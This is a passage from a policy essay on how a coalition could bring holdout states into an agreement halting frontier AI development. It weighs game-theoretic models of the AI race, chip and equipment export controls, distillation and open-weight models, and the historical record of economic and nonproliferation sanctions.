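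The argument also fails at an earlier step if racing is worth more than 1 to the state even when its rivals race too. The state then prefers an open race to mutual restraint, which game theorists call deadlock. The ambitious state in the table is in deadlock if its 80% chance assumes that everyone else is still racing. Reassurance won't bring in a state in deadlock, so the coalition has to change the payoffs.

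*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay posted on LessWrong in August 2026, calculates when the game becomes a stag hunt from how bad doom is compared with how good winning is. If doom is k times as bad as winning is good, the switch happens once the chance of doom passes 1/(1 + k). That threshold is 50% if the two are equal, 10% if doom is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is ninety-nine times as bad. Nine times as bad corresponds to a W of only about 1.11 on the scale used here. The essay treats that as a conservative assumption, since doom means losing control of the future and probably extinction. It is conservative for most people, but the governments most likely to hold out don't see it that way.

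How much a state fears losing doesn't affect the switch in the essay's model, because a state whose rival has halted can't lose the race. But the worse defeat looks, the surer a government will want to be that its rival has stopped before it stops too.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum try to show that the AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma by arguing that winning is worth less than racers think. They start with payoffs of 3 each if neither side races, 4 for racing alone, 0 for holding back alone and 2 each if both race. They first cut the payoff for a mutual race to 1, then cut the payoff for racing alone to 3 because they doubt it would bring a decisive advantage. Racing alone is then worth no more than mutual restraint, and they conclude that racing no longer dominates.

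That is only barely true. If the other side holds back, racing and restraint both yield 3. If the other side races, racing yields 1 and restraint yields 0. A state therefore never does worse by racing, and a slightly bigger prize would bring the dilemma back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against reading much into the numbers beyond their order, and they also want enforcement that raises the penalty for defection. Judging by their table, restraint would probably depend largely on that enforcement.

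Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, give the condition in a general form. Two countries each choose between a normal and an accelerated programme. The one that reaches AGI first gets A and the other gets B. If only one accelerates, the slower country still has a chance x of coming first, where x is less than one half. Acceleration by either country imposes a shared cost c, which stands for every kind of catastrophe. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

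(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and a stag hunt when the left side is smaller than c. If x is 0.2, for example, racing pays as long as 30% of the gap between first and second place exceeds the shared cost. Neither option is a halt, however. One of the countries always builds AGI in this model, so it fits a deal on safety standards better than a ban.

Abraham and colleagues also model a game with many rounds, in which AGI arrives in a random round and ordinary AI earns money until then. Cooperation is easier if AGI looks distant, because the interim earnings count for more and each country can punish the other's cheating in later rounds, which end once AGI arrives. A treaty that relies on the threat of future punishment is therefore likely to weaken as governments come to believe that AGI is close, even though they may want a treaty most at that point.

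Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions behind a race to ASI imply a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. If ASI would give its owner a decisive military advantage, they argue, racing toward it also risks war between great powers, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy, so a state that cares most about survival should prefer cooperation. Root (2026) uses a different set of models in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* and finds that conditions for cooperation could appear once the players count risks that accumulate as AI advances, such as misuse and proliferation.

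Much of the disagreement is therefore about the size of the danger, d, and the prize, W. People who call the situation a prisoner's dilemma mostly assume a large prize and a modest danger, while those who call it a stag hunt assume the reverse. Theory can't settle which values a particular government believes.

### Leaders, laggards and the price of entry

In practice one rival is ahead of the other, though it is convenient to assume they are equal. The published models disagree about whether the leader or the laggard is harder to bring into an agreement.

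In *Part III* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (a proposed add-on to AI chips that could prove how the chips were used), Aarne and Petrie (2025) ask when two powers would stay in an agreement. Their condition is the participation condition with L = 0. They consider 1.5 a reasonable value for W, which would be near 1 for a state that cares about little beyond its present position and somewhere from 2 to 10 for one that wants as much territory and wealth as it can get. They set d at 0.1, partly because the median respondent in a 2023 survey of machine learning researchers gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, and an uncoordinated race should carry a higher risk than that.

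With those values, neither side gains by cheating unless it has at least a 74% chance of winning the race that follows. Aarne and Petrie think a cheater would rarely have odds that good, because the other side would quickly notice and start racing too, keeping the cheater's chance close to 50%. The prospect of others racing is also the main check on the last holdout, since the jump to p = 0.95 assumes that everyone else stays halted while the holdout races. But a coalition that responds by racing gives up the safety it signed for, so it can use this threat to deter members from cheating only if it is willing to lose the agreement.

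Getting a leading state to join is harder than getting it to stay, because it already has good odds of winning. Aarne and Petrie say that joining could still make sense for a state with an 80% chance of winning, given plausible values of W and d. But at the values in their own example, staying out is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.08, compared with 1 for joining, so the leader would refuse. It would join if d were above about 0.17 or W below about 1.39.

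The shortfall is small, and they propose a remedy. Setting the agreement's value at 1 for both sides assumes very equal terms, and the laggard could offer concessions until the leader prefers to sign. Here, the concessions would have to raise the agreement's value to the leader by a little over 8%. A laggard might be able to offer that much, but the ambitious state with W = 3 would need a 92% increase, nearly doubling the agreement's value to it.

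Two simplifications in the analysis make agreements look sturdier than they are. Setting L at 0 treats conquest by a rival as no better than extinction, which Aarne and Petrie admit is unrealistic. With L = 0.3, the leader's value from staying outside the agreement rises from 1.08 to about 1.13. They also concede that a state with an enormous lead could spend some of it on safety, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. A separate error makes cooperation look harder than it is. They print the level of danger above which nobody would ever cheat as 1/W, but their inequality gives 1 − 1/W. At W = 1.5, the correct figure is one third, not two thirds.

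*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about who holds out. In its model, a frontrunner and a laggard each choose to pause or race toward ASI. Racing makes winning more likely, but a racer that wins has a 15% chance of losing control, a figure based on surveys of experts, while a pauser that wins has none. A safe win is worth 1, and the harm from losing control can be any multiple of that.

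Their formulas show how harmful losing control must be before each side pauses. Suppose the winner takes everything and both sides are fairly sure that ASI is possible. If the two sides are exactly level, both race when the harm from losing control is less than about 1.6 times the benefit of winning. Between 1.6 and about 8.9 times, each will pause if the other does, a stag hunt again. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. The thresholds fall if the sides are less sure that ASI is possible, or if coming second isn't so bad.

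Suppose the frontrunner's lead is large enough that it would win 88% of the time if both sides made the same choice, and that losing control is twice as bad as winning is good. The frontrunner pauses whatever its rival does, since it will probably win without taking the risk of racing. The laggard races, because racing against a paused leader raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. It would pause only if losing control were more than about 3.6 times as bad as winning is good. The holdout in this world, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion", is the state that is behind.

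The models give different results because they represent the agreement differently. In Roussel and colleagues' model, both sides keep competing after a pause, but more safely. The leader keeps its lead, so a laggard that joins accepts probable defeat. In Aarne and Petrie's model, an agreement preserves the current balance of power and has the same value for both sides, so the leader gives something up. MIRI's draft agreement, which would stop both countries, possibly for decades, is much closer to Aarne and Petrie's. Under a draft like that, the main concern is whether the leader would join. A short pause that left the ranking intact would be easier for the leader to accept but harder for the other states.

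Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful, which would move the world toward a pause. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the safety institutes that followed. This is evidence of concern, but governments give up far less by signing statements and setting up institutes than they would by halting AI development. Roussel and colleagues also cite President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, which Trump revoked in January 2025.

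### What the models leave out

The inequality assumes that a state knows its own odds, but states very likely don't. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI like planes or missiles, that measurements of what it can do are often wrong, and that a country may not know that a rival has already hacked its systems. Two rivals can therefore each expect to win. Suppose each of the equal rivals above believes its chance of winning is 70% when it is really 50%. Each then values the race at 1.12 instead of 0.8, and both refuse an agreement they would accept if they knew their real odds.

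States can also misjudge the danger. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries hold the same view of the risks, and propose that they could come to cooperate if that view became more pessimistic. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. That would keep d low in the holdout's calculation. It would also keep q low, because other governments would be less willing to attack a project they thought was harmless.

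The people who decide for a state may have different interests from the country's. Roussel and colleagues note that a governing party in the United States faces a presidential election every four years and may choose what helps it win over what serves the country for decades. A treaty's costs would start at once, while its main benefit would be that a disaster doesn't happen. Leaders' private interests may also differ from the country's. One reader of *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* commented that, for an individual in power, building superintelligence quickly might be the difference between dying of old age and living almost forever. The essay's author replied that government decision-makers mostly don't think in those terms, though the heads of AI companies might.

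Most of these models also have only two players, so they can represent the United States and China facing each other but not a coalition whose members have to agree on a punishment and share the burden of imposing it. The model by Armstrong and colleagues allows more teams, and in it extra competitors usually make disaster more likely.

A holdout will discount any threatened penalty by the chance that the coalition won't impose it. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that a treaty must enforce both participation and compliance, and warns that trade restrictions strong enough to do so may lack credibility and legitimacy. If the ambitious state thinks the coalition is only 50% likely to follow through, the threatened penalty has to exceed 1.84 rather than 0.92, which makes it worse than the catastrophe itself. Coalition members may also back down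 if they think the holdout is about to win, because they would then have a strong reason to get on good terms with it. Measures already in force before a state makes its choice avoid much of this problem, since a state that can't get the chips has a lower p whether or not it believes the coalition's threats.

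## Denying chips, chipmaking equipment and AI models

A state that can't get enough chips has to train its models slowly. An H100 running at half its rated speed performs about 5 × 10^14 operations a second. Ten thousand of them would finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in under eight months, but 1,000 would need more than six years, and many of the chips would fail before the end. A developer needs still more chips for experiments before a big training run and for running the model afterwards.

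How much denial lowers a holdout's chance of winning depends on who else is racing. A state with few chips and active rivals will probably lose because a rival finishes first, but a lone holdout whose rivals have all halted could still win slowly. Denying it chips then helps only if its project fails or takes long enough for the coalition to find and stop it. For the ambitious state in the earlier example, denial alone would have to cut the chance of winning from 80% to below 42%.

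### The chip supply chain

Denial is practical because so few companies can make AI chips. Nvidia, in California, designs most of them, and the US government can block its sales to any buyer. But design is the easiest step to replace. Google designed and deployed its first AI chip in about fifteen months, and Huawei designs its own in China. A state with its own designs would still need a factory that can make them.

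TSMC, in Taiwan, has about 90% of the market for making the most advanced processors. Scher and colleagues think that only two or three of its plants make most AI chips. Taiwan could stop exports of these chips to a holdout state, and so could the United States, through its foreign direct product rule, which extends American export law to goods made abroad with American technology. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, began making 7-nanometre chips around 2022, roughly four years after TSMC, and had to use older machines that make production slower and more expensive. A country with no chip industry would take much longer to make such chips.

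TSMC in turn depends on ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest circuits. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell one to China. ASML shipped its first prototypes in 2006, but chipmakers did not start mass production with EUV until 2019. A country copying the machine could be quicker, since it knows the method works and can hire ASML's former engineers. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype that produced the right light but had not yet made working chips. The official target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML also services the older machines that China already has, so the Dutch government could reduce the output of existing Chinese factories by forbidding ASML to repair those machines.

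The last bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate the market, so the South Korean and US governments could cut off almost any buyer. China's main memory maker, CXMT, was aiming to mass-produce in 2026 a generation of this memory that SK Hynix had been selling since 2022.

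Replacing one step in chipmaking while still buying the others is far easier than replacing them all. Scher and colleagues guess that a country would need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure if the world's existing chips and chip factories were gone. In a separate post, the MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that no country outside the agreement could make state-of-the-art chips if China, the United States and their close allies all took part. That seems right, but a holdout might manage with worse chips by using more of them and paying for the extra electricity, as Huawei's customers already do.

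### What the MIRI draft would deny outsiders

Under MIRI's draft, parties could normally sell AI chips to one another, and the agreement's technical body would track each sale. Sales to non-parties would face a presumption of denial, as would sales of chipmaking equipment. Even between parties, an equipment sale would need the consent of both the United States and China, because a state could otherwise join, build up its factories and then withdraw. The draft also requires authorisation to sell non-parties ordinary processors made at 28 nanometres or finer. These include the chips in phones and laptops, so refusing to sign would put much of a holdout's electronics industry at risk as well as its AI projects.

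The draft is less strict about remote use. A non-party could still rent chips in a party's data centre, where monitors would check that the non-party was not breaking the training limits. Scher and colleagues mention a complete ban on renting chips or using the coalition's AI models only as a possible further step. The milder rule depends on monitors being able to recognise a forbidden training run, but it also gives non-parties access that the coalition can later threaten to withdraw.

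The draft's research rules would deny a holdout expertise. Parties could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish prohibited research anywhere, and the rules would also bind their citizens and companies abroad. The MIRI Technical Governance Team wants researchers who move to a holdout to know that they risk arrest. It would also pay for former AI developers to move into safer work, which would also make them more expensive for a holdout to hire. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to frontier research, so a few emigrants could matter a great deal. But a threat of arrest won't deter someone who never plans to return, and nobody can take back papers that are already public.

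A holdout would keep the chips it already owned. MIRI's team expects this stock to shrink as chips break down and become obsolete, usually within a few years. Chips would still break down, but obsolescence would matter less than usual because the draft also bans research into better AI chips, so an old chip would stay competitive until it failed. A state that saw the agreement coming could also stockpile chips beforehand and finish a training run in months, long before they wore out.

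### US controls on China since 2022

The United States has tried to deny China advanced AI technology for four years, though without a treaty. In October 2022 it restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making advanced chips, and limited the help Americans could give advanced Chinese chip factories. Nvidia responded by designing slightly slower chips that fell just inside the limits. In October 2023 the United States restricted those too. It also covered more kinds of chipmaking equipment and extended the equipment rules to 21 other countries under US arms embargoes, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*.

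The policy then became less consistent. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. This left doubt about whether Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries still needed licences, and raised the question of whether Chinese firms had used subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100 (Quartz, 2026). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed only on 31 May 2026 that the licence requirement had applied all along (Crowell & Moring, *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau*, 2026). Even then, BIS let legitimate data centres keep using the chips they had (Holland & Knight, 2026).

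Meanwhile, Washington had relaxed the rules on direct sales. Since 15 January 2026, BIS has reviewed applications to sell China chips such as the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities* lists the conditions, which include proof of sufficient US supply, third-party testing in the United States, and checks on customers and remote users.

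Smuggling is hard to measure. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Anthropic describes a criminal case in which prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. That sum would buy about 80,000 H100 chips at the 2025 price in MIRI's draft, though servers also contain other expensive parts.

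China's own factories have not replaced the chips that export controls deny it. Anthropic, which wants tighter controls, cites an analysis of company roadmaps projecting that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. By the research group Epoch AI's count, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*). But Chinese companies have also used chips in other countries. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models in Southeast Asian data centres, which was legal because American law covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them.

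A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this route by treating remote access more like physical shipments (BIS 2026). Suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed, or about 758 H100s. Data centres already above it have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for American-owned buyers, and formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule.

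Running at half speed, 758 H100s would take about a month to pass the 10^24 FLOP limit above which the MIRI draft bans training outright, but more than eight years to reach 10^26. The American threshold is therefore better suited to slowing companies at the frontier than to enforcing a halt. It counts chips in one data centre or in several linked ones, so a company might also be able to stay under it by renting smaller amounts from unconnected sites, though training a single model across them would be difficult.

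The effect on Chinese companies could still be large. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses overseas compute entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The same report says the rule could delay the next flagship model from Moonshot's rival Z.AI into 2027. These forecasts were made within days of the rule taking effect, and the companies would benefit if Washington thought the rule too harsh. But the forecasts are the best sign so far that Chinese labs rely heavily on chips abroad.

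### The gap between Chinese and American models

The best Chinese open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download, is about three months behind the best American model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched the open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337 against 368 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. An earlier Claude model had reached Kimi's score 93 days before. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, and by this method it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears.

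Other measures give longer gaps. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) finds that Z.AI's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at cybersecurity, performs as well as closed models did six to seven months earlier (also reported in Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, October 2026). Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models generally lag closed ones by about 4.4 months, based on how long a task models can complete. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns that comparisons over several years are harder still, because each benchmark suits the models of its own period.

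Nobody knows how large the gap of three to seven months would be without the chip controls. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind in Raschka's comparison, nearly twice as far as Kimi, even though Amazon has no trouble getting chips. Skill, spending and decisions about what to release evidently matter too. The Chinese models were also built partly with smuggled chips, rented chips and copied answers, so their scores don't show what China could do under strict controls.

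The comparison also leaves out models that companies keep to themselves. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private, and Anthropic says that Chinese labs are starting to keep their best models closed. Test scores don't show how many copies of a model a country can run, either. If AI takes over AI research, a country with seven times the compute could run far more automated researchers than its rival, even if the rival's best model were almost as good.

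### Distillation, better algorithms and published weights

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger one's answers, saves a lab much of the cost of assembling good training data. Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of using thousands of fraudulent accounts for distillation. A former ByteDance researcher cited by Anthropic called distillation a shortcut that spares labs from building their own data pipelines.

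American companies can make distillation harder by spotting suspicious accounts and restricting what their models reveal. One of The Business Times' sources says better safeguards have already helped delay Z.AI's next flagship model, which the company had planned for November. The safeguards arrived at about the same time as the rule on remote compute, a combination that The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* also describes. It will therefore be difficult to tell which caused any slowdown in 2027.

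Distillation could bring a holdout close to the best models that a halted coalition still offers, but would help it much less in going beyond them. Training on those models' answers also takes chips, so a state with very few chips would gain less from distillation.

Better algorithms undermine chip denial more seriously because they reduce the number of chips a holdout needs. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute required for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. If that rate held, after four years the holdout with 1,000 H100s could match the capability of a 10^26 FLOP run using about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which its chips could finish in a month.

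That rate comes from a world in which many well-equipped labs publish their work, and a holdout cut off from chips and foreign researchers would surely progress more slowly. MIRI's team thinks such a holdout would need many years to offset the coalition's advantage in compute. But labs short of chips still look for ways to use less compute. In November 2026 Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, and said a new design let it match models three or four times its size.

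Published weights are the only leak that nobody can close afterwards, because any state can copy them, run the model on its own chips and remove its safeguards. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and many of them were openly available. MIRI's draft would limit further training of these models, but the limit would bind only states that join. Newer open models are much more dangerous. In an Epoch AI test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. Because the best open models are Chinese, an agreement that included China could at least stop most new open releases at the frontier.

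### Withdrawing access to models

A company that keeps its model's weights on its own servers can cut off a user or a whole country at any time, whereas chips keep working after delivery. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The order was not a response to a holdout state, but a coalition could use the same power against one.

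Losing access would immediately affect a holdout whose companies and researchers relied on American models. Anthropic says that Chinese labs use these models to speed up their own AI research as well as for distillation. But a state that lost Claude could switch to Kimi K3.1 Pro, which by Raschka's measure would set it back about three months, or somewhat more in fields such as cybersecurity. Denying access would give much more leverage if companies stopped publishing weights and the best models improved faster than the open ones. However, cutting off one customer gives every government that sees it a reason to build or buy its own models.

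### Self-sufficiency and containment

Critics of chip controls usually object that they give China a reason to end its dependence on American chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in 2025 partly for this reason, though they also cost Nvidia billions of dollars in sales. Chinese companies have little reason to buy Huawei's worse chips if they can buy Nvidia's. If they can't, Huawei gets guaranteed customers, along with the money and practical experience to improve its next chip.

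Anthropic replies that Beijing was spending heavily on self-sufficiency years before the controls began in October 2022, citing the Made in China 2025 strategy and a state investment fund for chips. It says there is little evidence that the effort will challenge American and allied leadership. It also cites an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who dismissed the idea that importing American chips would slow China's efforts to make its own. This is good evidence that China would have pursued self-sufficiency without the controls, but it does not show that the controls had no effect on how hard China tried or how willing its companies were to help.

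The objection that denial pushes states toward self-sufficiency is stronger against using denial to sustain a long halt than against using it in a short race, though people generally use the objection the other way around. If a full substitute supply chain takes ten years to build and AGI is only three or four years away, self-sufficiency will come too late to affect the race. But MIRI wants its agreement to last for decades if necessary, and a holdout with enough money and engineers could build a supply chain in that time.

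Denying a state chips can also convince it that an agreement is meant to keep it weak. The existing controls give China good reason to think so, because accepting limits on AI would not entitle it to any chips. Anthropic openly supports using the controls to secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. It argues that a large lead would make China more willing to cooperate on safety, and a state that is unlikely to win the race does have more reason to sign. But a large lead also gives the leader less reason to sign, as Aarne and Petrie's model shows, and a state that was racing only out of fear may become more afraid.

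The best answer to a holdout that objects to the denial is to end it when the state joins. MIRI's draft agreement would let members buy and run chips under supervision, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does with civilian nuclear technology. A holdout could still complain that the United States and China control the terms, but it could get chips by joining.

### Holdouts that own part of the chain

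Denial is most effective against a state that has to import all its advanced chips. A rich country with cheap energy might have enormous data centres but be unable to make the chips they run on. If the coalition stopped selling to it, it would have only its existing stock, whatever it could smuggle in, and the small amount of computing it could rent unnoticed.

A coalition would need the cooperation of the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea to deny chips to anyone else. If the Dutch government refused to join and let ASML sell freely, other holdouts could buy EUV machines. But ASML gets its light sources from its subsidiary in San Diego and its mirrors from the German firm Zeiss, so Washington and Berlin could halt production. That would stop the machines reaching the holdouts, but it would eventually hurt the coalition's own factories too. It makes sense to recruit these countries first,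 and MIRI's team names Taiwan and the Netherlands as key players alongside the United States and China.

China can already do almost every step of chipmaking, though its chips are worse and it makes far fewer of them. It also supplies minerals that other countries need to make theirs. In October 2025 it announced export controls on rare earths, which it later agreed to suspend in exchange for American concessions, as Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS issues one year suspension of affiliates rule expansion* describes. Cutting China off from foreign chips would slow it down, but it would keep making its own.

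## Economic sanctions and trade penalties

Economic sanctions are meant to change what a government wants, whereas denying a state chips limits what it can build, whatever its government wants. *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (Pape, 1997) makes a similar distinction between sanctions, which cut a country's trade so that its government will change its political behaviour, and economic warfare, which weakens the country so that it can do less. Chip controls are closer to economic warfare and, unlike sanctions, can succeed against a government that never gives in.

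### How sanctions are supposed to work

The coalition first threatens sanctions, telling the holdout what it must do and what penalties it will face if it refuses. If the holdout still refuses, the coalition imposes the penalties and promises to lift them once the holdout complies. The economic damage may persuade the government directly, or it may turn voters and businesses against the policy until the government has to drop it.

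Governments that impose sanctions tend to neglect the promise to lift them if the target complies. *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), political scientist Nicholas Miller's commentary for the Center for a New American Security, points out that the target has to believe this promise. If it expects punishment either way, it has little reason to comply.

A country that loses one trading partner looks for another. Secondary sanctions are meant to prevent this by penalising third parties that trade with the target. Eric Lorber, replying to Hufbauer's *Sanctions Sometimes Succeed*, writes that the US Treasury told European and Asian companies they could do business in American financial markets or in Iran, but not both, and that many left Iran. A 1996 American law had already threatened penalties for foreign firms that invested in Iranian oil and gas. But Hufbauer, Schott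 and colleagues (2007), in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, note that the US government waived the penalties for European firms, so Iran kept its access to Western capital and oilfield technology.

Trade with countries outside a sanctioning coalition can greatly weaken its sanctions. Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues, in *The Global Sanctions Data Base*, find that cheaper trade with other countries may offset the Western sanctions on Russia and could even leave Russia better off. An AI coalition led by both the United States and China would leave holdouts with fewer alternative trading partners. The MIRI Technical Governance Team observes that most countries with many advanced chips depend heavily on trade and technology from one or both.

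Treaty members can also apply economic pressure through a standing rule that they trade more freely with one another than with outsiders. Ordinary sanctions hurt the countries that impose them, as when European sanctions on Russian energy companies raise energy prices in Europe. Nordhaus (2015) argues in *Climate Clubs* that a small tariff on outsiders can instead leave members better off, because foreign sellers bear part of the cost. Members then have less reason to drop the tariff, and they don't have to agree on a new punishment every time a state refuses to join.

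### The general record

Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues compiled the best-known count of sanctions, which divides 174 cases between 1914 and 2000 into 204 episodes. They scored each episode on two scales from 1 to 4, one for how far the sanctioning side got what it wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed to that result, then multiplied the scores. An episode counts as a success if the product is 9 or more, which requires at least a 3 on both scales.

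By that measure, 70 of the 204 episodes succeeded, or 34%. Sanctions with modest goals, such as the release of a political prisoner, worked about half the time. Attempts to weaken a country's military potential succeeded 31% of the time, and attempts at other major policy changes 30%. Making a state abandon an AGI programme would belong with these harder goals. The bar for success is also fairly low, since Hufbauer and colleagues say that a score of 9 means only a modest contribution to a goal that was partly achieved.

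Pape reexamined the 115 cases in the 1990 edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* and accepted only 5 of the 40 classed as successes. He found that direct or indirect force had settled 18 of the 40, and he found no evidence in another 8 that the target had made the concession. He judged that 6 weren't economic sanctions and that 3 were impossible to assess. He attributed the poor record to nationalism, which makes people willing to suffer for what they see as the national interest, and to modern states' ability to find substitutes or shift the pain onto people with no power.

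Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a success. Pape counts only cases where sanctions worked on their own, while Hufbauer and colleagues also count cases where sanctions contributed to the success of a wider campaign. An AI coalition that kept force in reserve, as MIRI's draft proposes, would be running a wider campaign, so their figure of a third is more relevant to it. Pape's 5 in 115 is more relevant to a coalition that hopes sanctions will spare it from ever using force.

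In 2014, Hufbauer extended the count to 224 episodes and again found that about a third had succeeded. Since 1970, sanctions with major goals short of regime change had worked in 15 of 53 episodes, which is 28%, though the essay prints 22%. The United States acting alone had succeeded in 10 of 19 episodes before 1970 but in only 11 of 54 afterwards. Sanctions worked 46% of the time between countries that had been on cordial terms and 18% of the time between adversaries, and most of the successes against adversaries involved force or the threat of it.

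Governments now use sanctions far more often than they used to. *Economic Sanctions* (Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) draws on the Global Sanctions Database, which lists 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023. The number in force rose from about 200 to about 600 in the last ten years of that period. Complete trade embargoes, however, have almost disappeared, probably because they harm ordinary people and the countries that impose them. They covered 3% of all pairs of countries in the early 1990s and have covered less than 0.1% since 2003.

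Expectations of what sanctions can achieve have also fallen. After Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990, economists tended to think that sanctions would force it to withdraw within a year. Scholars agreed almost unanimously in 2022 that sanctions would do serious harm to Russia's economy but would not get Russia to leave Ukraine.

### Threats that leave nothing to count

These success rates may all be too low, because they mostly count imposed sanctions. If a threat works, the target backs down and there is often no episode to record. The states that go ahead despite the threat are those that care most about the policy or have least to lose from sanctions, so researchers end up studying the hardest targets. Hufbauer and colleagues include some threats, but nobody can list the governments that quietly decided against a policy because they expected sanctions.

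Nicholas Miller tried to measure this hidden effect for nuclear weapons in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014). In the late 1970s Congress passed laws that made the threat of American sanctions against states seeking the bomb much more credible. Using data on countries from 1950 to 2000, Miller found that states that depended on the United States for trade or security became less likely to start a weapons programme after the laws passed. Sanctions failed to stop programmes that were already under way. According to a Brown University profile of Miller, nearly a dozen countries began programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since.

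This is the most encouraging finding in the sanctions literature for anyone designing an AI agreement, but it may have other explanations. States that depend on the United States for their security often have its protection, so they have less need for a bomb. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was also gaining members over the same years. Miller's case studies strengthen the finding because they show individual governments changing course after specific threats.

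South Korea and Taiwan are the clearest examples. Both wanted a bomb in case the United States stopped defending them, South Korea against North Korea and Taiwan against China. In 1975 Washington warned South Korea that its nuclear plans put the whole relationship at risk, and early the next year South Korea cancelled its purchase of a French plant for extracting plutonium. Taiwan gave way in 1977, but it resumed the work in secret and the United States had to shut it down again in 1988. The threat worked quickly because going ahead would have brought about the loss of protection that each state feared. In *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (2014), the dissertation behind the study, Miller concludes that a threat can stop an existing programme if the state depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk of sanctions.

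Libya took much longer. Muammar Gaddafi seems to have wanted the prestige of a bomb and some protection from stronger enemies. The United States imposed a broad embargo in 1986, and Gaddafi gave up the programme in December 2003. By then he had spent a great deal on it and was still far from having a weapon. American forces had also just overthrown Saddam Hussein, so sanctions were only part of the reason he gave it up.

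Iran has always denied wanting a bomb, but most outside analysts think it wanted at least the option of building one quickly as a deterrent. The Security Council first imposed sanctions in December 2006, but the severe restrictions on Iran's oil sales and banks came only in 2012. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in July 2015, so heavy pressure seems to have taken about three years to work, after lighter pressure had failed for five. Even then, Iran kept the right to enrich uranium.

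Almost every country has sanctions on North Korea, but it still has nuclear weapons twenty years after its first test. Its leaders believe that the weapons keep them alive. The MIRI team cites North Korea as a good example of how the world can deal with a state that pursues dangerous technology. The case shows that many governments can agree to punish such a state, but an AI agreement would have failed if the state it punished still ended up with the technology.

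A holdout's expectations of AGI would therefore matter as much as the size of the penalty. A state that races out of fear and relies on the coalition for its defence resembles South Korea in 1975. Many of the countries with many chips also resemble South Korea in how much they stand to lose. The comparison is much weaker for a government that hopes to dominate others, because nobody can offer it a substitute for dominance.

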